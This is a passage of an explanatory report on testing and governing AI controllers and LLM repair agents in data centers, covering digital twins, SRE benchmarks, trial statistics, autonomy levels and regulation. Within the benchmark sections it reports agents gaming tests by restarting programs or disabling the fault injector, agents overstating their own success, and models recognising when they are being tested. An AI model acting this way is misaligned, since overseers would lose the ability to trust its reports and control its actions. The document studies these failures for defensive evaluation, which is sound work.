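The rollback test needs data that the new version has written, because an empty test database would hide the format problems described earlier.

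### From a simulator to part of a live plant

*LC-Opt* (Naug, Guillen and colleagues, 2025) sets out a four-phase path for testing learned controllers of liquid-cooled data centers. The first phase uses a digital twin, a simulation matched to measurements from a particular plant, in this case the cooling system of the Frontier supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Naug and colleagues have built this simulator, but the other three phases are only planned.

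In the first phase, engineers train the controller in the simulator and develop the guardrails that will keep it within its temperature and power limits. This is the only phase in which they can safely let the servers overheat to see what happens.

In simulation, the best learned controller kept the servers between 20 °C and 40 °C for 95.6% of the time, compared with 76.9% for a rule-based controller, while the cooling towers used 13% less power. The servers were still outside the range for about an hour a day, though some of that time may have been on the cold side, which is harmless. The same design trained with a different learning algorithm kept them in range only 84.3% of the time. A controller that does well on one plant still needs testing on another, because it may not perform as well there. On a simulated plant with 15 cabinets instead of 5, the best controller kept the servers in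 range 86.2% of the time, and the towers used slightly more power than under the rule-based controller.

The second phase, called hardware in the loop, connects the controller to a small physical cooling system. Its valves may stick or respond late, unlike simulated valves, which open exactly as far as the software commands. Engineers can also use the system to check the simulator's predictions of how the equipment responds.

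In the third phase, the controller runs in shadow mode at a real data center. It receives live sensor readings and makes decisions. The software records these decisions and compares them with those of the existing controller. Shadow mode can reveal a sensor connected to the wrong input, a decision that takes too long, or a forbidden setting proposed under real conditions. Engineers can also run the recorded decisions through the guardrails and count how many would have been rejected.

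But shadow mode can't show what the controller's actions would have done. Suppose a room is at 24 °C and the learned controller proposes slowing the fans by 5 percentage points. The existing controller keeps the fans as they are, the room stays at 24 °C, and five minutes later the learned controller makes the same proposal. After an hour the log contains 12 sensible proposals. In live control, the room would have warmed after the first few, and the log doesn't show whether the controller would have stopped slowing the fans in time.

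A language-model agent in shadow mode has a similar problem. If it proposes restarting a service and an engineer fixes the fault another way, nobody learns whether the restart would have worked. The agent's next proposal then responds to the system as the engineer's repair left it, not as the restart would have. Disagreement with the existing controller or the engineer also doesn't show which was right.

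Only the fourth phase, supervised control of a non-critical part of the plant, tests the full loop. The controller sends its settings through the plant's ordinary control system, so that system's guardrails stay in place.

### How errors in a digital twin affect its verdict

A digital twin can also screen actions while a plant is running. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Loop Control in DCVerse*, describe a system that does this in five steps:

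1. Software updates the twin with the latest sensor readings.
2. Several learned controllers each propose an action.
3. The twin simulates every proposal. If one would break a limit, the software replaces it with the nearest permitted action.
4. The software selects the best action, and an expert can approve it, change it or choose a more cautious one.
5. The plant carries out the action.

The researchers built a digital twin of a real data center and adjusted it to match past measurements. Its average errors ranged from 0.5% for return water temperature to 2.9% for chilled-water pump power. They trained many controllers in the twin and discarded those that learned poorly, wasted energy or broke limits.

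A controller that adjusted only the air-handling units saved 3.08% of the cooling system's energy compared with a rule-based one. Another, which also adjusted the chilled-water temperature, saved 4.09%. Both kept the air entering the servers between 18 °C and 27 °C and its humidity between 30% and 60% throughout. However, all of these results are predictions from the twin rather than measurements of the plant.

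The twin's average error for the whole plant's power was 1.86%, which is large next to a saving of 4.09%. Suppose the twin predicts that the plant will use 1,000 kilowatts under the rules and 959 under the better controller. If the first prediction is correct but the second is 1.86% too low, the true figure for the controller is 977 kilowatts and the saving is 2.3%. If the second is 1.86% too high, the saving is 5.8%. Errors that affect both predictions equally would cancel out, but a new controller often uses settings for which the twin had little past data to match.

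The better controller saved energy by choosing colder water. This made the chillers use more power and the pumps less, so the result depends on the twin predicting both effects accurately.

The evidence on safety has a larger gap, because the published accuracy figures don't cover the temperature or humidity of the air entering the servers, the two quantities with limits. Even a low average error for these wouldn't be enough, because a guardrail has to work on the hottest afternoon.

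Zhang and colleagues also give a formula for how far the twin's verdict can be wrong. If the starting conditions are known exactly, the controller's total score in the twin can exceed its true score by at most

2γRα / (1 − γ)²

Here, R is the largest possible reward for one step, and γ is the weight of each step's reward relative to the one before. α is the twin's largest error in predicting the probabilities of what happens next, over all conditions and actions. With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.001, the limit is 19.8R, about a fifth of the 100R that a perfect controller could earn. With α = 0.01, the limit is 198R, which exceeds that 100R and so guarantees nothing. Small errors matter because each prediction starts from the previous one, so the errors accumulate.

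Testing controllers in the same digital twin they were trained in can also hide the twin's errors. If the twin underestimates how fast a room warms, the controllers learn to exploit that error, and the test repeats it. Testing on a separately built model or a small physical plant would be more convincing.

### Causing failures on purpose

Fault injection means deliberately breaking something to see how a system and its controller respond. *SRE-Marathon* (2026) describes a live test application in which faults arrive continuously. The same random seed always produces the same sequence of faults, so engineers can give two agents identical problems. The designers add a fault to the catalogue only after confirming that it causes the intended failure and that the system can recover. Without the recovery check, an agent could fail because no repair was possible.

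Some popular fault-injection tools imitate symptoms by dropping network packets or slowing processors. Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) object in *SREGym* that the only real repair is then to switch off the tool. They prefer to inject a defect that an agent can find and correct, such as a wrong port number.

A test copy of a system often lacks connections that the real one depends on, so operators also deliberately cause failures in live systems. They start with a small part and have somebody ready to end the exercise. They should break the same things an outage would. Stopping DynamoDB's Enactors during an exercise, for example, would have revealed how many recovery tools depended on them.

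Operators of a cooling plant will naturally choose a quiet day for such an exercise, so they have to adjust the result for full load. If the backup takes four minutes to start, servers producing 300 kilowatts would warm the 10 cubic metres of water in the earlier example by 1.7 °C in that time. At the full load of 1 megawatt, the rise would be 5.7 °C.

Rollbacks can fail too. Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Governed Capability Evolution*, tested upgrades to the software of a simulated robot arm. When an upgrade's behaviour drifted after activation, rollback succeeded in 79.8% of cases. Shadow runs also exposed 40% of the regressions that sandbox tests alone could not reveal. These rates may not carry over to a data center, but an operator who has never rehearsed a rollback doesn't know how often it will work.

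*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) recommends testing the rollback procedure, which should cover more than the old configuration. To restore an agent, engineers may also need its earlier memory, the matching versions of its tools, and its traffic-routing settings. They need to find out before an outage which of these are missing.

### Repair tests for language-model agents

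Researchers test repair agents by installing an application on a small cluster, injecting a fault and giving the agent access. The tests differ most in what counts as a successful repair. The 83% in the table comes from Clark and colleagues, who reran problems from AIOpsLab and ITBench with SREGym's checks.

| Test | Problems | When a repair passes | Recent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIOpsLab | 48 | Every service is running | 83% of repairs, on problems reused from AIOpsLab and ITBench |
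| ITBench | 42 on reliability | The alert has cleared | As above; 47% for naming the fault in recorded data |
| SREGym | 90 | The fault is gone and the system is healthy | 65.4% for diagnosis and repair together, on an extended version |
| Incident-Arena | 20 | The service works under traffic, and the repair is lasting and safe | 64.3% |

AIOpsLab scores an agent separately on detecting an incident, locating it, finding its cause and repairing it. Its check that services are running can pass an application that gives wrong answers. Similarly, Clark and colleagues report that an agent could pass 8 of 18 ITBench repair problems by repeatedly restarting programs, which clears the alert but leaves the defect in place. In both tests, an agent could also find and switch off the program that injects the fault.

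The 47% comes from a 59-problem version of ITBench in which agents only have to identify the fault. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported it in May for Claude Opus 4.7, which cost $5.38 per problem. Newer models may do better.

SREGym hides the fault-injection program from the agents it tests and checks the live system instead of the alert. It also adds disk and operating-system faults, as well as harmless disturbances that agents have to ignore. A language model grades each written diagnosis on nine yes-or-no questions, and a diagnosis needs at least seven of the nine to pass. On a sample of 100, the model's grades matched a human expert's 95% of the time.

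With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the coding agent Claude Code correctly diagnosed and repaired 60.7% of the problems in a quiet environment and 53.7% with disturbances. The agents tended to pursue the first odd thing they found, even when they had already seen evidence of the real fault. When Claude Code's diagnosis was wrong, its repair still worked 54% of the time. Such repairs are useful during an outage, but they may not work the next time if nobody understands them.

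On the 13 problems whose failure types are unique to SREGym, Claude Code's score fell to 28.2% in the quiet environment but was 48.7% with disturbances. Disturbances are unlikely to make an agent better, so the difference mostly shows how unreliable a score from 13 problems is. When disk reads failed, every agent blamed the application, and none suggested checking the disk. No agent fully explained the self-sustaining overloads, the kind of failure that prolonged several of the outages described earlier.

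The newest SREGym result in the table comes from Li and colleagues, who gave agents a series of 200 incidents. The agent that wrote its own detectors and repair instructions solved 65.4%, and one with no memory solved 62.7%. The difference is about five incidents and could be due to chance. A third agent, which searched through full records of its past incidents, solved only 31.8%, partly because it kept pursuing whichever past incident it had found first.

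*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) uses the strictest check of the four. After the agent stops, the service must handle traffic properly for three minutes. The testing software then restarts the service or triggers the fault again to see whether the repair lasts. An agent also fails if it damaged protected data or changed something outside its task. For every problem, the researchers confirmed that a correct repair passes and that doing nothing fails.

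Checking whether repairs are safe can change test results a lot. Fu and colleagues cite a test on live databases in which human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of the problems, while the best automated method safely repaired 17.9%. Hugging Face's *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail Using IT-Bench* argues that a success rate alone is not enough to engineer a reliable system. An operator also needs to know whether the failed repairs did nothing or made the outage worse.

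### What test environments leave out

Most of these tests use small demonstration applications with artificial traffic. They contain few of the old records, forgotten connections and simultaneous changes by other teams that complicate a real outage. Cloudflare, for example, missed the fault in its clean-up task because its staging data was unrealistic. The tests are also usually short. GuardedAct's sandbox simulates only 60 seconds, so a repair that slowly fills a server's memory would pass.

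Physical simulators have similar gaps. LC-Opt doesn't yet model the temperature of individual chips, and its installation instructions use heat and weather data from a cold day. A controller could do well on those data and still fail in a heat wave.

An agent may also recognise that it is being tested. Fu and colleagues cite a study in which Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older Google model, scored 0.83 at telling tests from real use, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If an agent is more careful when it recognises a test, its test score will overstate its safety in production. Incident-Arena's instructions avoid obvious clues, but a small cluster with one injected fault is itself a clue. Guardrail tests that send bad commands from a script don't have this problem.

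### Google's nightly tests

Google tests its repair agents every night on a changing collection of recent incidents from its own systems. These incidents include real faults and complexity, but someone has to establish the right answer for each one. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe three grades of label for these answers. Software produces Bronze labels using simple rules. It also produces Silver labels, whose reliability Google checks against Gold labels verified by human experts.

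The grades matter because wrong labels distort an agent's measured score. Suppose an agent chooses the right repair in 95% of incidents, but 10% of the labels are wrong. If the two kinds of error are unrelated and a wrong label never matches the agent's answer, the measured score is 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%. If the labelling software and the agent make the same mistakes, the measured score will be too high. Google therefore regularly has experts review a varied sample of incidents.

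Collecting expert labels is tedious, so Google does it during normal work. When an engineer reports that an incident is under control, the system suggests which repairs ended it, and the engineer accepts, corrects or rejects the suggestions. This is a sensible way to get many labels, but a tired engineer may accept a suggestion that is only nearly right, so a second expert could check a sample of the accepted suggestions.

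A language model grades the agent's investigation, but fixed software grades the repair. The repair counts only if its parameters, including the program and the version, exactly match the expert label. In AWS's data-format example, rolling back to version 2 was safe but rolling back to version 1 was not, and a lenient grader that checked only for "roll back" might accept either.

Exact matching gives an agent no credit for a different repair that would also have worked. The score therefore somewhat understates the agent's ability, which is better than overstating it when the agent will act on production. The incidents in the nightly tests are already over, so the agent's repair changes nothing and, as in shadow mode, nobody can observe its side effects.

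### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose an agent completes n independent trials without a harmful action. If its true rate of harm is p, the probability of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. An operator needs about 3,000 clean trials to support a claim that fewer than 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, and about 30,000 for 1 in 10,000. If one harmful action occurs during testing, the requirement for 1 in 1,000 rises to about 4,700 trials.

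Even a rate of one harmful action in 1,000 may be too high. An agent that takes 100 actions a day would then cause harm once every ten days on average.

The trials also have to be independent. Ten incidents with the same cause mostly test the same ability, so an agent that handles the first correctly will probably handle the others too. A rough correction from survey statistics is

effective trials = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

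Here m is the number of trials per type of incident, and ρ is the correlation between their results, from 0 to 1. Incident-Arena, for example, ran 3,000 trials on only 20 problems, or 150 trials per problem. The next table shows what 3,000 clean trials would prove in different cases.

| 3,000 clean trials | Effective trials | Upper bound on the harm rate |
|---|---|---|
| All independent | 3,000 | 0.1% |
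| 20 problems, ρ = 0.1 | 189 | 1.6% |
| 20 problems, ρ = 0.5 | 40 | 7% |
| 20 problems, ρ = 1 | 20 | 14% |

Rerunning the same 20 problems therefore adds little, and testing new kinds of incident is much more useful. Fu and colleagues account for this by calculating their margins of error from the variation between problems.

Testing the guardrails separately can greatly reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose 149 clean trials show that the agent proposes a harmful action less than 2% of the time, and 59 deliberate bad actions, all blocked, show that the guardrail misses less than 5% of them. Together, these results suggest that fewer than 0.1% of actions would cause harm, after 208 trials instead of 3,000. The confidence falls to about 90%, because either bound could be wrong. The calculation also works only if the deliberate bad actions resemble the agent's real mistakes. If the guardrail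 can't recognise most of the agent's mistakes, such as restarting a healthy service that looks faulty, the true rate could be close to 2%.

### An evaluator that is too generous

More trials don't help if the evaluator marks harmful results as good. Lonkar simulated this in November 2026 for agents that propose changes to their own instructions or tools. Each simulated campaign had ten proposed updates, each equally likely to be useful or harmful. On a scale from 0 to 1, a useful update raised the true score by 0.25 and a harmful one lowered it by 0.10. The system accepted an update if the measured improvement was, with statistical confidence, at least 0.05.

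When the evaluator overstated every improvement by 0.10, a harmful update appeared to make no difference, and the system accepted none in 3,000 campaigns. When the evaluator overstated improvements by 0.25, a harmful update appeared to raise the score by 0.15, and the system accepted at least one in 2,997 of the 3,000 campaigns. About three campaigns would have contained no harmful updates by chance, so the system probably accepted a harmful update in every campaign that contained one.

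Increasing the tests per update from 5,000 to 80,000 made no difference, because more tests only make the measurement of the wrong quantity more precise. The result also depends on the numbers chosen for the simulation. Here, the danger begins when the evaluator's optimism exceeds about 0.15. An error of 0.25 is large, but real evaluators can be worse. In the earlier test by Li and colleagues, agents without an independent judge overstated their success rate by 0.64 on the same scale.

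Lonkar proposes comparing the evaluator with a more trustworthy one, such as human experts, on a separate sample for each update. The system then subtracts the largest plausible overstatement from the measured improvement. With this correction, it accepted no harmful updates in 3,000 campaigns, which by the formula above puts the rate below about 0.1%. But the correction needs a lot of data. With 5,000 tests in each sample, the system accepted only 53% to 76% of the useful updates, and it needed 20,000 tests in each to accept them all.

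The comparison sample also has to resemble the real test. In another simulation, the evaluator overstated improvements by 0.05 in the comparison sample but by 0.25 in the test. The corrected system accepted a harmful update in all 3,000 campaigns. An operator could make the same mistake by checking a digital twin against measurements from mild weather and then using it to approve settings for a heat wave.

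## Who decides how much a controller may do alone

Someone has to decide what evidence is required before a controller gets each extra permission, and someone has to be able to withdraw that permission later, because test results don't settle how much freedom the controller should have. Engineers at Google and Microsoft have each published a five-level autonomy scale for this purpose.

### Two scales with different numbers

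The table matches the levels Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe for Google with those in *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*, the paper on Microsoft's network agents.

| What the agent may do | Google | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing; people investigate and repair | L0, Manual | No equivalent |
| Investigate and suggest a repair that a person carries out | L1, Assisted | 0, Advisory |
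| Carry out a repair once a person approves it | L2, Partial | 1, Supervised |
| Act alone, with a person reviewing the action afterwards | Within L3 | 2, Monitored |
| Act alone in approved types of incident | L3, High | 3, Autonomous |
| Resolve unfamiliar incidents in several steps, changing the plan as needed | L4, Full | No equivalent |
| Revise its own operating procedures | No equivalent | 4, Self-improving |

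A level 2 agent waits for approval on Google's scale but acts alone on Microsoft's, so an operator buying an agent should ask what it may do without approval rather than rely on its level.

The highest levels also involve different risks. A mistake by Google's L4 agent affects the incident it is working on, but a mistake that Microsoft's level 4 agent writes into a procedure can recur in every later incident of that type. The Microsoft agent's past record also becomes less useful, because it earned that record with the old procedure.

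An autonomy level applies to a type of work, not to the whole agent. Google's AI Operator is currently at L3 for minor incidents and L2 for critical operations. If it can't find the cause of an incident, or the incident is outside its limits, it passes the incident to an engineer with the full history of its investigation.

An operator can get some of the benefit at L1, before accepting the risk of letting an agent make repairs automatically. Google tested an L1 tool that suggests a likely cause to the engineer on call, and it cut the average time to bring an incident under control by 10%. Google also reports that L1 dashboards that gather the relevant evidence automatically cut this time by about 44% in the incidents they support. The 10% figure is more reliable because it comes from an A/B test, which compares results with and without the tool.

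### How an agent gains and loses authority

Google promotes an agent from L2 to L3 only for specific, well-defined situations, and only after the agent has built a sustained, statistically significant record of matching repairs verified by Google's experts. Microsoft's system requires an agent to meet thresholds for all five of these measures from live operation throughout a minimum period: success rate, time to resolution, and the rates of unnecessary repairs, automatic rollbacks and human overrides.

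Neither paper gives the thresholds, so the following example uses invented ones. An agent repairs faulty links between network switches, about five a day. It starts at Microsoft's level 1, and the operator will promote it after 12 weeks and at least 300 repairs if it stays within these limits:

| Measure | Limit | Agent's record |
|---|---|---|
| Failed repairs | 3% | 2.0% |
| Unnecessary repairs | 3% | 2.5% |
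| Rollbacks | 3% | 1.5% |
| Proposals that engineers rejected | 5% | 2.9% |
| Average time to resolution | 15 minutes | 9 minutes |

The agent moves to level 2 and works well for two months. Then a firmware update changes how the switches count errors, and healthy links start to look faulty. Half of the agent's repairs now fail because they interrupt links that were working.

Microsoft's system has a circuit breaker for each category of incident. If too many repairs in a category fail within a set time, the breaker demotes the agent in that category. In the example, the limit is 4 failures in the last 20 repairs. The agent reaches it after about eight repairs, or less than two days, and then needs approval again. A limit of 2 failures would demote it after about four repairs, but an agent with the normal failure rate of 2% would also reach that limit in 6% of groups of 20 repairs. With a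 limit of 4, this happens in about 1 group in 1,700.

Separate records for each category matter because a low average failure rate can hide a high rate in one category. Suppose the agent handles ten categories of equal size, with a failure rate of 50% in one and 2% in each of the others. The combined rate is 6.8%, which wouldn't trigger a demotion if the overall limit were 10%.

Microsoft also has a global circuit breaker, which can return the whole system to only giving advice. It covers failures spread across repair categories, such as when a faulty model update raises the failure rate to 12% everywhere. Each category would have two or three failures in its last 20 repairs, too few to trip its own breaker, but there would be six failures in a day across all categories instead of the usual one.

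Demotion doesn't correct the agent's diagnosis. The agent will keep proposing to reset healthy links, and engineers who don't know why it was demoted may approve the resets. Once somebody has fixed the problem, the agent should start a new record, because its earlier repairs show little about how it handles the new firmware.

Upgrading an agent's language model raises the same problem. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* that an upgrade can change the agent's behaviour overnight while its monitors are still tuned to the old model. It would be sensible to return an upgraded agent to the approval level until it passes the tests again.

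A rare fault that occurs twice a month would take more than 12 years to produce the required 300 repairs. Merging it with more common faults would fill the quota sooner but hide failures in the rare category. Injected faults are a better source of evidence. If engineers can't produce enough of them, the agent should keep asking for approval.

Who may change the level also matters. Carlucci and colleagues studied the public safety documents of AI developers, whose coding agents can change the companies' own software and infrastructure. They found a named authority for expanding an agent's use but none for restricting it, though one may exist internally. A data center operator should name someone who can restrict an agent, and the engineer on call should be able to demote one at once without asking the team that built it.

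### Good controller or weak alarm?

A low rollback rate can mean that the agent rarely makes harmful repairs or that the alarm rarely detects them. The next table shows three hypothetical cases of 1,000 repairs each, ignoring false alarms.

| Case | Harmful repairs | Share the alarm catches | Rollbacks | Harmful repairs left in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good agent, good alarm | 10 | 90% | 9 | 1 |
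| Poor agent, weak alarm | 50 | 20% | 10 | 40 |
| Poor agent, good alarm | 50 | 90% | 45 | 5 |

The first two agents have almost the same rollback rate, well below the 3% limit in the earlier example. The third exceeds that limit at 4.5%, although it leaves far less damage than the second. A promotion rule based on rollbacks can therefore reward an operator for having a weak alarm.

Engineers can estimate how many repairs are harmful by separately measuring how often the alarm catches harmful changes. If they make 100 harmful changes on purpose and the alarm catches 20, then 10 rollbacks in live operation suggest about 50 harmful repairs. They should also check a random sample of the repairs that nobody reversed, because the deliberate changes may be easier to detect than the agent's real mistakes.

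An alarm can also get weaker while the agent stays the same. Carlucci and colleagues describe how teams might remove monitoring rules that haven't caught anything for a while and let exceptions to the agent's permissions accumulate. Each decision seems reasonable but reduces control. The researchers predicted this from public documents and did not observe it. If it happened, the rollback rate would fall, which would seem to justify a promotion.

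*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* reports that the system automatically rolled back a small percentage of repairs, and that every rollback finished in time. This is good evidence that the rollback mechanism works, but it does little to support giving the agent more authority, because we don't know how many harmful repairs the checks missed.

The override rate has the same weakness. Engineers may accept nearly every proposal because the proposals are good or because they have stopped reading them.

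### What facility operators accept

The people who run the buildings are more cautious than the cloud companies' software engineers. For *Global Data Center Survey 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026), the Uptime Institute, a data center advisory and certification body, asked 613 operators which decisions they would leave to an adequately trained AI system.

| Use of AI | 2025 | 2026 |
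|---|---|---|
| Analysing sensor data and prioritising alarms | 73% | 71% |
| Predictive maintenance | 70% | 65% |
| Writing operating procedures | 55% | 55% |
| Controlling equipment, such as cooling set points within fixed ranges | 35% | 31% |
| Arranging staff shifts | 21% | 24% |
| Changing the configuration of equipment | 14% | 16% |
| None of these | 6% | 9% |

About twice as many operators accept letting a controller adjust set points within fixed ranges as accept letting it change configurations. The fixed range may be part of the reason, but the two tasks also differ in other ways.

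Trust fell for three uses, rose for two and stayed the same for one in Donnellan and colleagues' figures, although they say it declined across most uses. With about 600 answers a year, even the five-point fall for predictive maintenance could be due to chance.

The earlier decline is much clearer. When Uptime asked simply whether operators would trust a trained AI system to make operational decisions, 76% said yes in 2022, 64% in 2023 and 58% in 2024, according to the Uptime Institute's *Global Data Center Survey 2024* (2024). Common objections were that nobody could see how the AI reached a decision or hold it accountable, that extra network connections made attacks easier, and that the control system was one more thing that could fail.

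The Uptime Institute's *Global Data Center Survey 2025* (2025) replaced that question with the list of uses, so the two series can't be joined. Comparing the 58% with this year's 31% for equipment control would wrongly suggest a sharp fall in trust, and comparing it with the 91% who didn't choose "none" would wrongly suggest a sharp rise.

The survey doesn't specify the type of AI, so some respondents may have had a chatbot in mind and others a cooling optimiser. Few operators have used AI built for data centers, and those who have rarely publish their results, for fear of helping competitors. The answers are therefore better evidence of what operators would permit than of how well the systems work.

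The share of operators who saw a lower risk of human error as a benefit of AI fell from 55% in 2024 to 51% in 2025 and 40% in 2026.

### Approval at machine speed

Operators who don't trust an agent to act alone can have a person approve each action, but their attention is limited. If an engineer spends five minutes on each proposal and the number of proposals then quadruples, the engineer has 75 seconds for each. Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect reviewers of AI-written code to get tired and approve changes without really checking them.

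More time solves only part of the problem. An agent usually submits its explanation with the proposed change, and a reviewer who reads the explanation first tends to check whether the change matches it. Carlucci and colleagues argue that even careful reviewers do this. A better approval screen would show the measurements before the agent's explanation, so the engineer can form an independent view.

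Showing the risk can also help if the odds shown are accurate. *Building trust* (Weinschenk, 2024) describes an experiment in which people used an AI system's suggestions to deal with a burst water pipe. They trusted the suggestions less when they had more to think about, unless the system displayed the odds of each decision going wrong. Weinschenk recommends such displays to increase trust. For an approver, more trust is useful only if the suggestions deserve it, so the operator should compare the displayed odds with actual outcomes.

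A correct decision can also arrive too late. Carlucci and colleagues identify a 30-minute monitoring delay as one of the gaps. In that time, the Elasticsearch agent described earlier could complete 12 runs, with about 360 tool calls. If a 130-kilowatt AI rack loses its cooling, waiting even one minute for approval could use up all the time available to respond.

Google has engineers review designs and policies instead of individual changes. Promotion to L3 works similarly, because a person decides in advance which repairs the agent may make, under what conditions and on how many machines. This gives the person time to think without delaying the repair. But it works only for situations somebody foresaw, so unusual cases and irreversible actions still need individual approval.

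### Should people keep practising manual work?

Papapanagiotou and colleagues consider it counterproductive to preserve manual skills that don't scale, and want engineers to supervise agents and verify test data instead. The Uptime Institute's *Preventing skill decay as AI use expands* (2026) warns that staff who rely on AI may lose their skills, and calls this an often-overlooked operational risk.

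Google is right to automate routine repairs. Operators don't need to practise restarting thousands of servers one at a time, and giving routine incidents back to them would make outages longer.

People still have to take over when the automation itself fails. AWS's engineers repaired DynamoDB's directory by hand because none of the Enactors could, and Cloudflare's engineers ended the November 2025 outage by manually inserting an old file. AI Operator also hands engineers the incidents it can't solve, which are likely to be the hardest. If ten engineers share 100 incidents a month and an agent takes over 90, each engineer's practice falls from ten incidents a month to one, probably a difficult one.

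Google's plan also depends on skills it may weaken. The company's experts verify the right answers for the nightly tests, and AI Operator learns from records of how people investigated past incidents. If engineers rarely handle incidents, they will produce fewer of these records and may become worse at spotting a wrong answer.

Written procedures can preserve some of this knowledge. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* says that Microsoft's playbooks record what previously only senior engineers knew, so less is lost when those engineers leave. The playbooks help with known faults, but agents hand over the incidents that their playbooks don't cover.

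Uptime's warning is therefore a stronger argument for maintaining the skills that people need in an emergency: stopping the controller, running the plant or service without it, and restoring a known-good state. Regular drills can maintain these skills, and a two-hour exercise every three months takes less than half a percent of an engineer's working time. In April 2026, for example, Cloudflare practiced using backup access, which trained people for when their usual tools don't work.

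In the Uptime Institute's 2026 survey, 53% of operators had difficulty finding qualified candidates. Uptime suggests that AI could simplify some jobs and so help fill entry-level posts sooner. People hired into those jobs may never have learned the manual procedures, so they may need more than refresher drills.

### What the law requires

The EU AI Act has stricter rules for AI systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure. The rules for this group will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

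The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which moved the date, also narrowed the definition of a safety component. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A system used solely for non-safety aspects of automation or performance optimisation doesn't qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

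Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, the operator must also be a "critical entity", a status that governments assign under a separate EU directive. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) notes that the same AI system is outside this category if its operator lacks that status.

The first two rows of the table are examples from the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*. The other rows are inferences from the new definition and the draft guidelines, and assume that the operator is a critical entity.

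| System | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| AI that controls the fire alarms in a cloud data center | Yes |
| AI that manages support tickets, predicts network load or optimises the network | No |
| Learned controller that saves cooling energy, with separate protection against overheating | Probably not |
| AI monitor that has to stop dangerous overheating itself | Probably |
| Language-model agent that restarts failed software services | Probably not |

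An AI-based guardrail may therefore face stricter rules than the AI controller it supervises. Operators can avoid some of these rules by using simple, conventional software for the guardrail. The cooling controller is the least certain case, because the definition includes danger to property and overheating can damage servers. Independent protection makes it easier to argue that a failure of the AI would not endanger anything.

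The duties for high-risk systems include risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. Oversight means that people must be able to monitor and stop the system, but they don't have to approve every action. The Act doesn't prescribe autonomy levels or promotion thresholds, so the operator sets them.

Companies that provide or use AI must already take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, even if their systems aren't high-risk. The amended Act doesn't require them to guarantee any particular level of literacy. A course on an agent's limits would count towards this duty, but the duty doesn't require staff to practise running a cooling plant without the agent.

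High-risk systems already in use before December 2027 are exempt unless their design changes significantly, according to McCann FitzGerald. Public authorities have until August 2030 to make theirs comply. It isn't clear whether letting an existing system act without approval would count as a significant design change, so an operator who plans to do this with a safety component after the December 2027 deadline should get legal advice first.
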